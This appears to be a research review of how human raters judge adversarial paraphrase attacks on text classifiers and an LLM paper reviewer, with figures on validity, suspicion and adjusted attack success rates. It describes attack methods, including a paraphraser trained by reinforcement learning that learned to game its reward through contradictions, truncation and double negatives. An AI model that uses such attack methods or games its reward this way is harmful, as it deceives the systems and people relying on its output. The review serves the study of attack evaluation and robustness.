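The paraphrasers of 2018 were small translation-style systems that often produced broken sentences. Current language models rarely do, so annotators might find fewer problems in their paraphrases.

In October 2026, Pfründer and colleagues compared rewrites by people with rewrites by Llama 3.3. Both were trying to fool a classifier that sorts personal stories into true and made-up ones. The researchers recruited 349 raters to check whether the rewrites had kept the original meaning. Each rater saw ten texts, each with a three-sentence summary of the original story, and rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether the text "follows realistically from the summary". Some of the texts were unaltered originals.

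| Text | Mean rating |
| --- | --- |
| Originals | 3.56 |
| Rewrites by Llama 3.3 | 3.66 |
| Rewrites by people | 3.15 |

Llama's rewrites scored 3.66 out of 5, a score best judged against the originals, which scored no higher. The small difference between the two was not statistically significant. People's rewrites scored clearly lower than both. By contrast, Pfründer and colleagues note that in an earlier contest, which allowed only word substitutions, people's changes stayed valid more often than those of automated attacks.

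The summaries make this a lenient test, because a rewrite can lose details that the summary never mentioned. In one story, the narrator picks up a niece at about nine, takes her to breakfast and decides to forget about dieting for the day. A human rewrite kept the time and the remark about dieting. Llama's first attempt dropped both and added a closing line about creating "lasting memories". A three-sentence summary might well omit these details too, and raters would have no reason to mark Llama down for losing them. Llama's tidy, generic prose may even have helped its score.

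The researchers removed the lowest-rated human rewrites until the statistical evidence that the rest scored below the originals had dropped to a set level. This excluded 70 of the 293 human rewrites and none of Llama's 278. The researchers calculated attack success rates only after these exclusions.

| Direction of the attack | People | Llama 3.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made-up story passes as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
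| True story passes as made up | 52.2% | 4.2% |

This procedure makes the two groups comparable on average, but it doesn't apply the same standard to every text. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the lowest-rated human rewrite that stayed in scored about 2.7. Under the same assumption, about 6 percent of Llama's rewrites stayed in with lower scores, as did about 9 percent of the untouched originals, which shows that a low rating does not always mean a change in meaning.

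In January 2026, *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* reported a more direct check. The attack targeted a language model that reviews papers rather than a text classifier. It generated eight paraphrases of an abstract in each of 32 rounds and used the review scores to guide later attempts. It discarded paraphrases that a program scored as too different from the original or too unnatural. Three doctoral students then compared the resulting paraphrases of 64 abstracts with the originals, rating their similarity in meaning from 0 (completely different) to 2 (exactly the same).

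| Rewrite | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain paraphrase | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Optimised paraphrase | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Attack with no constraint on meaning | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The plain paraphrases are a useful control for changes in meaning caused by the search. An attack that searches through hundreds of versions could easily end up with one that raises the score by overstating the paper's results. The raters found no significant difference in meaning between the optimised and plain paraphrases, so the search doesn't seem to have caused much extra drift. They also gave the unconstrained attack low scores, which shows that they could recognise a change in meaning.

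However, these averages don't show how many abstracts failed. A mean of 1.7 could come from 70 percent perfect matches and 30 percent partial ones, or from 85 percent perfect matches and 15 percent with a completely different meaning. The second case would be much worse for anyone counting valid attacks.

Language models don't automatically preserve labels, either. Leite and colleagues used prompts that invited changes in content, and more than a quarter of the persuasive rewrites they checked no longer matched their original label. The prompt probably matters as much as the model's fluency.

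Some recent studies of paraphrase attacks have no human check. Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, attacked Bangla sentiment classifiers that they had already trained to resist attacks. They report success rates of 15.3 percent for paraphrasing and 21.5 percent for back-translation, and rely on an automatic similarity score to screen the rewrites. They acknowledge that human annotators still need to confirm that the rewrites keep the original meaning and label. They print three successful paraphrases as examples and say that one of them changed the meaning. *LBA* (2026), on a word-level attack, does report labels from human evaluators, alongside GPT-4o's judgements of meaning and fluency.

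### How the design affects the result

The studies differ in almost every choice that a researcher has to make when setting up a human check.

| Study | Rewrites sampled | What raters saw | Question | Comparison texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iyyer and colleagues, quality | Ordinary outputs | Rewrite and original | Three-point paraphrase scale | Back-translations |
| Iyyer and colleagues, labels | Flips only | Rewrite alone | Task label | Back-translations |
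| Ribeiro and colleagues | Best flip for each original, if any | Rewrite and original | Similarity from 1 to 5 | Adversaries written by people |
| *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization* | Outputs of the attack | One text at a time | Task label | Originals |
| Pfründer and colleagues | Best attempt, flip or not | Rewrite and summary | Agreement from 1 to 5 | Originals |
| *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* | Highest-scoring paraphrase | Rewrite and original | Equivalence from 0 to 2 | Plain paraphrases |
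| Leite and colleagues | All outputs | Rewrite and evidence | Truth label | None |

Whether annotators check ordinary outputs or flips probably matters most. A reasonably good classifier tends to change its answer when the correct answer has changed, so invalid rewrites are more common among flips than among all outputs. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 rewrites, and 50 are invalid because their original label is no longer correct. If the classifier changes its answer on 80 percent of those 50 and on 10 percent of the 950 valid rewrites, there are 40 invalid flips and 95 valid ones. Invalid rewrites then make up 5 percent of all outputs but about 30 percent of flips.

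The two studies by Iyyer and colleagues may show an effect of this kind. Workers said that 18 percent of SCPN's ordinary outputs were not paraphrases, and they disagreed with the gold label on 23 percent of its SST flips. The share of ordinary outputs with a wrong label was probably well below 18 percent, because many sentences that fail as paraphrases would still keep a label as broad as "positive". The studies used different sentences, so the size of the effect is unknown.

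By the same arithmetic, the share of flips that are valid should fall as classifiers improve. If the classifier in the invented example changed its answer on only 2 percent of the faithful rewrites, there would be 19 valid flips and still 40 invalid ones. Two-thirds of the flips would be invalid, although the attack had not changed. Iyyer and colleagues trained a more robust classifier on SCPN's paraphrases, which reduced the share of SST examples broken from 41.8 to 31.4 percent, but they report no separate label check for the remaining flips.

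The nearest evidence comes from a word-level attack. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports human judgements on altered fact-checking texts, 96 percent of them aimed at a classifier trained to resist attacks. Only 7 percent kept their meaning, while 63 percent changed it and 30 percent were nonsense. The attack method probably caused much of this loss of meaning, because it deleted words and inserted replacements that fitted the context but could mean the opposite. Without the same check on an ordinary classifier, it is unclear how much the classifier's resistance contributed.

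Showing raters the original can shift the results in either direction. Raters judging whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning need the original or a substitute, and the full original exposes small changes that a summary would hide. When raters assign labels, the original can bias them. Someone who has just read a glowing review may label its garbled paraphrase positive because they know what it was supposed to say. Iyyer and colleagues avoided this by showing only the paraphrase. The evaluators in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization* labelled originals and rewrites from the same shuffled set, so they may have remembered one version when they labelled the other.

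Turning ratings into a validity rate also requires a cutoff, and the choice of cutoff can change the rate a lot. Of SCPN's outputs, 62 percent are valid if only grammatical paraphrases count, and 82 percent are valid if ungrammatical ones count too. Asking evaluators to label the text requires no cutoff, but it does require a rule for combining several people's answers. If each of five evaluators independently matched the gold label 77 percent of the time, their majority would match it about 92 percent of the time. Real evaluators tend to make mistakes on the same difficult texts, so the gain would be smaller. But the majority vote may explain part of the difference between the perfect score on Yelp and the 77 percent for SCPN.

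As controls, originals show how often raters reject unchanged text, and plain paraphrases show how much of the damage comes from rewording alone, before any search for flips. A study that had people label a few hundred flips along with their originals and some plain paraphrases could separate ordinary disagreement, paraphrasing errors and the effect of selecting flips. None of the studies in the table did all of this.

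## Do adversarial sentences read naturally, and does it matter?

A rewrite can keep its label and meaning and still read unnaturally. Word-level attacks often have this fault. In the largest study of how people perceive adversarial text, participants thought a computer had altered 60 percent of the attacked texts, compared with 21 percent of the originals. Paraphrases by current language models probably raise much less suspicion. Researchers disagree about whether a successful attack has to read naturally, and the answer depends on who reads the text after the classifier processes it.

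### Grammar, fluency and suspicion

A text is grammatical if it follows the rules of the language. Researchers check this by asking people to look for errors or by running a grammar checker. Workers judged 14 to 19 percent of SCPN's outputs to be correct paraphrases with faulty grammar. Morris and colleagues found that 38 percent of the changes from two word-level attacks introduced grammatical errors.

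Fluency is how easily and idiomatically a text reads. People can rate it on a scale, but many studies use perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts each word from the words before it. For a text of N words,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

If a language model gives every word in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity is 20, and more predictable text scores lower. *Q-FAKER* (2025), which generates adversarial texts against detectors of spam, toxic language and other harmful content, measures fluency by perplexity and counts added grammatical errors separately.

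Perplexity can be a poor guide to how natural a text seems to readers. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) built a simple attack that damaged grammar more than the established attacks they compared it with, yet its texts were more fluent as measured by perplexity. They suspect this is because language models are trained on so much informal writing.

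Tonni and colleagues reprint examples from a test of suspicion, in which ten judges decided whether each film review was real or computer-altered. Seven judges suspected a review in which TextFooler had changed "predictable plot and paper thin supporting characters" to "predictable conspiring and paper lean favours qualities". Only one suspected another review, in which the same attack had changed "really rather special" to "really rather singular". Five judges suspected an untouched review that described a "tearjerker" told with "a heavy irish brogue", so unusual vocabulary alone can make people suspicious.

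### The largest study

The 60 percent figure comes from *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), a survey of 378 adults. The researchers ran nine word-level attacks against sentiment classifiers for film and service reviews, using texts of at most 50 words. They tested no paraphrase attacks.

Each participant first read five attacked texts and five originals, one at a time in mixed order, and never saw two versions of the same text. They labelled each one positive or negative, answered whether it followed grammar rules, rated the clarity of its meaning from 1 to 4, and decided whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they tried to pick out the altered words in four more attacked texts, knowing how many words had been altered, and then compared those texts with the originals.

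| Attack | Readers chose the gold label | Readers suspected alteration | Clarity (1–4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 |
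| All attacks | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.60 |
| Originals | 88.78% | 21.43% | 3.44 |

Participants gave the gold label to 71.86 percent of attacked texts and 88.78 percent of originals. For five of the nine attacks, the first five in the table, they gave it significantly less often than for the originals. Participants disagreed with the gold label on 28 percent of attacked texts but also on 11 percent of originals, so the attacks themselves account for about 17 points. Dyrmishi and colleagues overstate the damage by treating the full 28 percent as cases where the attack changed how people understood the text.

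Texts that looked natural weren't necessarily valid. BAE raised less suspicion than any other attack except FGA, but readers gave its texts the gold label only 55 percent of the time, which is little better than guessing. TextFooler's texts were almost as easy to label as the originals, yet readers suspected most of them. BAE and CLARE both use a language model to suggest words that fit the sentence, but these words can change its meaning, since "hate" fits in most places where "love" does.

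Suspicion was closely related to clarity. Participants suspected 87 percent of the attacked texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5 percent of those they rated "very clear", which is close to the rate for originals.

When participants knew how many words the attack had altered, they found 52 percent of them, about twice the rate expected from random picks. Judging by the counts in the paper's appendix, the attack altered roughly a quarter of the words in these texts, so random picks would have found about a quarter of the changes.

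The grammar results are harder to interpret. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants saw errors in 38.9 percent of attacked texts and suspected 44.6 percent of the texts with errors and 73.0 percent of those without, which surprised the researchers. But the question was whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the published figures record the answers as participants gave them, the finding is reversed, and readers suspected 73.0 percent of the texts they considered ungrammatical and 44.6 percent of those they considered grammatical. The 38.9 percent may then be the share of attacked texts that readers found grammatical.

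This reading would also explain two other odd results. Participants apparently saw fewer errors in texts with more altered words, and BERT-ATTACK had the lowest error rate when its texts appeared alone but the highest when they appeared beside the originals. The side-by-side question was clearer because it was directly about whether the attack had introduced errors. Participants answered yes for 40.6 percent of texts, while an automatic grammar checker found errors in only 17.7 percent of adversarial texts.

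The choice of texts also affected the suspicion rate. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included texts with widely varying proportions of altered words, and more than a quarter of the judgements in the first part concerned texts with 35 to 40 percent of their words altered. Suspicion rose with the number of altered words, so texts from an attack that usually changes only two or three would probably look more natural in practice. FGA, whose texts readers suspected least, could change at most 20 percent of the words. That limit may have helped, but IGA had the same one and readers suspected 59 percent of its texts. *Elephant in the Room* similarly found that readability fell as the attacks grew stronger.

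Tonni and colleagues found a much smaller difference between altered and original texts. Raters scored film reviews, some original and some altered by one of three word-level attacks or a character-level attack, from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text, with no alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). They gave a 4 or 5 to 27 percent of the altered texts and 17 percent of the originals. If every score above 1 counts as suspicion, the rates are 71 and 61 percent. Raters suspected many originals too, so an attack's suspicion rate means little without the same raters' rate for originals. The gap is about 10 points at either cutoff, compared with 39 points in the larger survey. The two studies used different attacks and different questions, so it's hard to say how noticeable word-level attacks are in general.

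Suspicion in this study was also almost unrelated to automatic measures of how similar the altered text was to its original. None of the eleven correlated with it more strongly than 0.14. A filter that keeps only similar rewrites therefore can't be relied on to keep natural ones.

### What should carry over to paraphrases

The findings about altered words don't apply to paraphrases, because a paraphrase may replace every word, leaving no particular one to identify as altered. The 60 percent suspicion rate probably doesn't carry over either. Dyrmishi and colleagues told participants that a computer-altered text was one in which a program had replaced some words with others, and the attacks produced many words that didn't fit. A paraphrasing model writes the sentence as a whole, so its words usually fit together.

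Findings about readers are more likely to hold. One is that people disagree with the gold label on some unaltered texts. Participants in the 2023 survey rejected it on 11 percent of the originals. If the workers who checked SCPN's film-review flips would have done the same, then paraphrasing did not cause roughly half of their 23 percent disagreement. The link between clarity and suspicion should also hold, and it suggests that a clear, fluent paraphrase would look little more suspicious than an original.

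Natural text can also be invalid. That should remain true, and it matters more as paraphrasers improve. For example, a naturalness check would probably pass Llama 3.3's version of the story about the niece, although the version left out details. Someone has to compare such rewrites with the originals to find what is missing.

Some losses of meaning are more obvious than others when readers compare an altered text with the original. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025), raters compared 1,800 customer reviews with versions altered by TextFooler, scoring each pair from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). The average score was 2.82, but it was 3.12 for the 100 reviews in which the attack had changed a name. In a review about cables imported from "the us and china", for example, the attack changed "china" to "porcelain".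 Changed names explained only a tiny part of the variation in scores, but a paraphraser that invents or changes names would probably bother readers for the same reason, even if its sentences read smoothly.

The question about suspicion would need new wording for language-model paraphrases. Asking whether a text was "written by a human or computer-altered" makes sense when a program has edited a person's sentence. But if a model wrote the whole text, a reader might correctly guess that a machine was involved and still accept the text as an honest review. Asking whether readers would trust or report the review would be closer to what an attacker cares about.

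### Should an unnatural flip count?

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that naturalness matters when adversarial text is meant for people. Fake news, phishing and hate speech have to get past a detector and then affect a reader. In their example, an attack put the name "Donald Hobo" into a fake news story. The detector no longer recognised the story as fake, but readers would hardly believe it.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, adds that grammar-checking software can also catch faulty text, which makes such text a weak attack on a real system. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) says that an attack must not be easily noticed by people, but it uses automatic substitutes for human checks because those are slow and expensive.

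Chen and colleagues reply that someone posting abuse wants only to get past the filter and convey the abuse, and has no reason to care how many changes the text contains or how well it reads. They therefore rank attack success, preserved meaning and a small number of queries to the classifier first, and small changes and text quality second.

Their human ratings support part of this argument. Annotators scored how well each attack preserved the harmful meaning, out of 2. On toxic language, the researchers' own crude attack scored 1.98, against 0.87 for TextFooler and 0.35 for BERT-ATTACK. None of these is a paraphrase attack, but the scores show that text can look terrible and still keep its harmful meaning. Odd spelling needn't suggest a machine either, since *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) collected more than 600,000 altered spellings from texts that people had written.

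The claim that readers would reject unnatural text also depends on readers acting on their suspicions, which could lead them to reject a lot of genuine text. If one review in 100 is adversarial, a moderator who deletes everything that looks altered would delete about 35 genuine reviews for every adversarial one, at the suspicion rates in the 2023 survey.

Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news are more effective when they are fluent, and they give quality a lower priority only where it conflicts with the other aims. In 2022 they also considered paraphrase attacks unlikely in practice, because an attacker would need a paraphrasing model. Anyone can now get a fluent paraphrase from a chatbot, so attackers have less reason to settle for unnatural text. For paraphrases, the remaining conflict is mostly between changing the classifier's answer and keeping the message.

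### How the threat model decides

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which deals mostly with images, audio and video, shows that the limits on what an attacker can change depend partly on whether the human observer wants the attack to succeed. People watching a pirated boxing match do, so they will put up with obvious cropping. A security guard watching for disguises does not, so a disguise has to look like an ordinary face. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example.

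The same reasoning can be applied to text.

| Purpose | Who reads the text | Does success require naturalness? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting abuse past a filter | The target and other users | No, if they still understand it |
| Advertising through spam | Possible customers | No, but fluent text probably sells more |
| Phishing or posting fake reviews | People the attacker must deceive | Yes |
| Getting past a filter and a moderator | Someone looking for tampering | Yes |
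| Showing that a classifier makes errors | Annotators who decide the label | No, if the label is clear |
| Testing a classifier on everyday wording | Annotators who judge whether a user might write it | Yes, though everyday errors are acceptable |

Sources disagree about whether adversarial texts used to train a classifier need to be high quality. The 2019 survey accepts faulty text only for this purpose, whereas Chen and colleagues want high-quality examples for training and consider quality secondary in security tests. Both positions can be reasonable. A filter meant to catch misspelled abuse should probably be trained on some, while a filter for edited news articles has less need for it.

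Where success does require naturalness, a study has to set a limit on suspicion. A limit of zero would be unfair because readers in the 2023 survey suspected 21 percent of unaltered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues propose the rate for originals as the target. This works for comparing whole attacks, but not for deciding whether a particular flip counts, and almost all sentences in their survey received only one yes-or-no judgement. Morris and colleagues instead collected ten judgements per text and called a text suspicious if the share of judges who thought it was altered exceeded a preset limit. Researchers can use such a rule to remove individual flips and recalculate the success rate, but they need several readers for every text.

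## How does counting invalid outputs inflate the attack success rate?

Once annotators have judged a sample of an attack's flips, correcting the success rate takes one multiplication:

validity-adjusted success rate = ASR × v

The adjusted success rate is the raw rate multiplied by v, the share of flips that annotators judged valid. If an attack flips the classifier's answer for 60 percent of originals and annotators accept two-thirds of those flips, the adjusted rate is 40 percent. The annotators have to judge a sample of flips, because ordinary outputs are usually valid more often and would make the adjusted rate too high.

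Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, apply the correction to each rewrite separately. For N originals that the classifier labelled correctly, they calculate

VASR = (1/N) × Σ Fᵢ × Hᵢ

where Fᵢ is 1 if rewrite i flips the classifier's answer and Hᵢ is 1 if the rewrite is valid. When an attack produces one rewrite per original, as theirs did, this equals ASR × v. AdvGLUE, a benchmark of adversarial texts, uses the name "curated ASR" for a similar figure.

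In both formulas, an invalid rewrite counts as a failed attempt and stays in the denominator. Pfründer and colleagues instead removed the lowest-rated human rewrites before calculating the rate, so those rewrites left the denominator as well. Suppose an attack flips the classifier's prediction on 60 of 100 originals, and annotators reject 20 of those 60 rewrites and 5 of the other 40. Counting the rejected rewrites as failures gives 40 out of 100, or 40 percent, which is the chance that the attack produces a valid flip. Removing them gives 40 out of 75, or 53 percent, which is the chance that a valid rewrite fools the classifier.

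### How the classifier's accuracy affects the valid share

Take a paraphraser that changes the true label in 5 percent of its outputs, and a two-class classifier that is right about 95 percent of texts, whether or not the paraphraser has changed their label. The classifier abandons the original label in two cases:

- The label has really changed and the classifier gets the new one right. This happens for 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75 percent of outputs.
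- The label is still correct and the classifier makes a mistake. This happens for 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75 percent of outputs.

With one output per original, the ASR is 9.5 percent, and half of the successes are invalid. A researcher who had annotators check ordinary outputs would find 95 percent valid and report an adjusted rate of 9.0 percent, nearly twice the true rate of 4.75 percent.

More generally, if the paraphraser changes the label in a share d of its outputs and the classifier has accuracy a, then

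invalid share of flips = d·a / (d·a + (1 − d)(1 − a))

More than half of the flips are invalid when d is greater than 1 − a, meaning the paraphraser changes labels more often than the classifier makes mistakes. With the same paraphraser and a 99 percent accurate classifier, about 84 percent of flips are invalid. With a perfect classifier, all flips are invalid, but the attack still has an ASR of 5 percent.

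Real attacks don't meet the assumptions exactly. They search for wordings that confuse the classifier, so its error rate is higher on their outputs than on ordinary text, which adds valid flips. The same search can also favour wordings that change the correct label. In tasks with three or more classes, the classifier can then predict a third label that is also wrong.

### What changes when an attack has several tries

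Most attacks try several candidates for each original. The next table shows the results when the same paraphraser gets ten tries per original, assuming the candidates are independent, meaning that whether one changes the label or confuses the classifier doesn't affect the others.

| | Classifier 95% accurate | Classifier 99% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASR, one candidate | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Valid rate, one candidate | 4.75% | 0.95% |
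| ASR, ten candidates | 63.1% | 45.6% |
| Valid rate, search stops at the first flip | 31.6% | 7.3% |
| Valid rate, search continues past invalid flips | 38.5% | 9.1% |

With ten candidates per original, the ASR for the less accurate classifier is 1 − (1 − 0.095)¹⁰, or about 63 percent. If the attack stops at its first flip, that flip is valid half the time, so ASR × v correctly gives the share of originals for which the attack returns a valid flip, about 32 percent. But an attacker who could recognise invalid flips and keep going would find a valid one for 1 − (1 − 0.0475)¹⁰ of originals, or about 38.5 percent. ASR × v therefore underestimates how many originals have at least one valid flip among their ten candidates. To find that number, annotators would have to judge every flip for each sampled original.

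The table also shows how an uncorrected ASR can understate progress. The better classifier makes one-fifth as many mistakes, but its ASR is only about a quarter lower, because most of the flips counted against it come from paraphrases that changed the correct label. Real candidates aren't independent, so trying ten of them would probably raise all these rates by less than the table shows.

### Evidence from successful and failed attacks

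If flips are a biased sample, rewrites that fool a classifier should keep their label less often than rewrites that don't fool it. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, collected the figures needed to check this, though for word substitutions rather than paraphrases.

The researchers asked 43 crowd workers to change a sentiment classifier's answers on a total of 170 film reviews by replacing single words while preserving meaning and grammar. The interface showed the workers the effect of each round of changes immediately and highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier. From each attempt, the researchers kept the first version that flipped the answer or, if none did, the version that brought the classifier's confidence in the gold label lowest. Other workers then rated the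 sentiment of these versions from 1 to 5, and a version counted as keeping its label if its average rating was on the correct side of 3. The researchers put four automated attacks through the same test.

| Attack | ASR | Kept the label, successful attacks | Kept the label, failed attacks | ASR × valid share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 90% | 28% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 98% | 33% |
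| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 97% | 35% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 100% (one text) | 92% |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | No failures | 82% |

In every attack with enough failures to compare, successful edits were valid less often than failed ones. The gap is widest for human edits, at 32 points, which is far too large to be chance with about 80 reviews in each group. Checking all the human-edited reviews together would have given a valid share of about 74 percent and an adjusted success rate of 36 percent. Checking only the successful edits gives an adjusted rate of 28 percent.

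The true rate of label preservation may be somewhat lower than the table shows, because Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts with an average rating of exactly 3. A text whose sentiment has become unclear would often get that rating.

People probably did worst because the highlighted words tended to carry the reviewer's opinion. They flipped 86 percent of reviews in a practice round without the rule about meaning and grammar, but 49 percent with the rule, and many of those flips still broke it. Long reviews are somewhat less likely to lose their original sentiment when a word changes. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", and raters still gave the text the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of the review was clearly negative.

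### Evidence from better classifiers

Cen and colleagues tried the same rewrites on two classifiers, so their study is a good test of whether the valid share falls as classifiers improve. They had GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B, an older and much smaller language model, rewrite 400 false claims from FEVER once under each of five instructions. The classifiers compared each rewrite with evidence from Wikipedia. The language models received no feedback from either classifier, so they couldn't tailor their rewrites to either one.

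An automatic check decided whether each rewrite still made the original false claim. Adding up the published counts for all ten combinations of language model and instruction gives these totals:

| Classifier | False claims labelled correctly before the attack | ASR | Valid share of flips | Validity-adjusted rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 331 of 400 | 40% | 35% | 14% |
| Gemma-7B | 375 of 400 | 35% | 14% | 5% |

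The two classifiers have about the same uncorrected ASR, but after the correction, the more accurate one is about three times as hard to fool.

In many of the invalid flips, the paraphrase corrects a false claim. For example, GPT-4.1 rewrote the false claim "Danger UXB is a desk" as "Danger UXB is a television series," which is true. A classifier that stops labeling the claim false is right, but the change is counted in the ASR as a successful attack.

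One of the five instructions told the language models to weaken or remove details of the claim, which makes invalid rewrites likely. Under this instruction, Mistral-7B's ASR against Gemma was 78.4 percent, but its adjusted rate was 0.27 percent. Without that instruction, the valid shares rise to 42 percent for BERT and 20 percent for Gemma, so the difference between the classifiers remains.

The check was also stricter than label preservation. It rejected a rewrite that replaced one false claim with another, even though a classifier that accepted the new claim would have been wrong. Its decisions matched those of two expert annotators on 87.5 percent of 400 sampled outputs. The published figures imply that the experts considered about 45 percent of these outputs valid, well above the 14 percent of flips that passed the check for Gemma. But the experts judged ordinary outputs, so the check's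 accuracy on flips is unknown.

A similar decline appears when people write the test sentences from scratch. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), crowd workers read a passage and wrote a sentence that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, as instructed, while trying to make a model choose the wrong relation. Other workers checked the sentences that fooled the model. In the first round, the model misclassified 29.68 percent of the sentences according to their writers, but the checkers confirmed errors on only 18.33 percent, or 62 percent of the apparent errors. The second round used a stronger model, and the figures were 16.59 and 8.07 percent, so the confirmed share was 49 percent. In the third round, it was 47 percent on passages from Wikipedia, the source used in the earlier rounds. Writers had up to five tries per passage in the first round and ten in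 the later ones, so the extra tries may account for some of the decline.

Selecting examples can have this effect even if nobody writes or rewrites any text. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) started from existing test sets and removed the examples that were easy for a chosen model. The original annotators had disagreed on a disproportionate number of the remaining examples. Phang and colleagues point out that such disagreement can be genuine and doesn't prove a label wrong. Still, a model's "error" on these examples is weaker evidence of a fault.

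### A paraphraser trained to cause flips

In the examples so far, invalid rewrites arise by accident or because an instruction invites them. An attack can also learn to produce them. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, started with an ordinary paraphrasing program and trained it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries things out and adjusts itself towards whatever earns a reward. The reward for rewriting x as x′ was

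r = max(0, min(10, 35 × δ × V))

V is the drop in the classifier's confidence in the gold label, and δ is 1 if the rewrite passes all the automatic constraints and 0 otherwise. A drop of 29 percentage points is enough for the full reward. A separate penalty discourages the program from drifting too far from its original way of paraphrasing.

The constraints were as follows:

- A program that detects contradictions had to give a probability below 20 percent that the rewrite contradicted the original.
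- An automatic similarity score had to be at least 0.8.
- A program that judges grammar had to consider the sentence probably acceptable.
- The length had to stay within 30 characters of the original.
- The rewrite could not add a phrase such as "however" at the beginning or end.

The paraphrase model gets the same reward whether the classifier has made a mistake or the text has really become more positive. Only the constraints discourage changes to the text's true label, so the model can gain reward by learning any such change that the constraints miss.

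Roth and colleagues attacked classifiers of film reviews and of short financial news items labeled positive, neutral or negative. The program generated 48 candidates per original, and an attack succeeded if at least one candidate changed the classifier's answer and met the constraints. On the financial news, training raised the attack success rate from 11.3 to 88.1 percent, according to the paper's tables, though its text gives 82.0 percent for the best result. The strongest of the nine rival attacks, which replaced, added and deleted single words, reached 91.2 percent, but it queried the classifier an average of 1,331 times per original.

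Three annotators then judged, from an investor's point of view, whether successful rewrites of the financial news had the same sentiment as the originals, and the majority decided.

| Attack | ASR | Kept the label | ASR × valid share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphraser before training | 11.3% | 100% | 11.3% |
| Paraphraser after training | 88.1% | 59% | 52% |
| Strongest rival | 91.2% | 50% | 46% |

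Training multiplied the paraphraser's raw attack success rate by about 7.8, or by about 4.6 after correcting for invalid outputs. The rival method has a higher raw rate than the trained paraphraser but a lower corrected rate.

However, the 88.1 and 59 percent figures come from different versions of the trained program. The annotators judged rewrites from a setting that produces more varied candidates, where the ASR was about 80 percent after training and 13.2 percent before. Those figures give an adjusted rate of about 47 percent, a gain from training of about 3.6-fold, and a lead of one percentage point over the rival.

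One example shows how a rewritten sentence can stop matching its original label. The original said that a company "will reduce a maximum of ten jobs", which the dataset labels negative. Before training, the program wrote rewrites such as "In addition, the company will eliminate up to ten jobs." After training, it wrote that the company "has succeeded in reducing" the jobs, "will also see success in reducing" them or "will benefit from reducing ten jobs". These versions still mention the job cuts, and an automatic measure would rate them as similar to the original. But an investor would reasonably take "will benefit" as good news, so a classifier that labels the sentence positive is arguably correct.

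The program added the same kinds of phrases to many different originals. It also tried cruder tricks during training, which the researchers illustrate with a review saying that a film "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye":

| Trick | What happened to the review | Does the label survive? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradiction | It lost "fails to", so the film now hits the bull's-eye | No |
| Truncation | It ended after "ambitious and well-intentioned" | Probably not |
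| Double negative | The film "fails to fail to hit" the bull's-eye | No, if read literally |
| Added phone number | A number appeared twice at the end | Yes, but the text looks odd |
| Foreign words | "Ambitious and" became "ambitieux et" | Yes, but the text looks odd |
| Synonym | "Hit" became "strike" | Yes |

Roth and colleagues added the length limit and the ban on "however" after seeing the program exploit very short sentences and contrast phrases. They did not restrict the other behaviours, and they acknowledge that the constraints could not filter out every bad example.

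### How firm the 59 percent is

The human check covered 41 originals. All three attacks had succeeded on 18 of them, and only the trained paraphraser and the rival had succeeded on the other 23. The annotators judged several of the trained paraphraser's rewrites per original, but these resemble each other, so it is safer to treat the sample as 41 independent cases. The 95 percent confidence interval is then about 44 to 73 percent for the trained paraphraser's 59 percent, and about 35 to 65 percent for the rival's 50 percent. These intervals overlap too much for the check to show which attack keeps labels more often.

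The untrained paraphraser's perfect score is based on only 18 originals, so its true rate could be around 82 percent. Those 18 may also have been easy cases, since every attack had succeeded on them. Still, a fall from 100 to 59 percent is hard to explain by chance.

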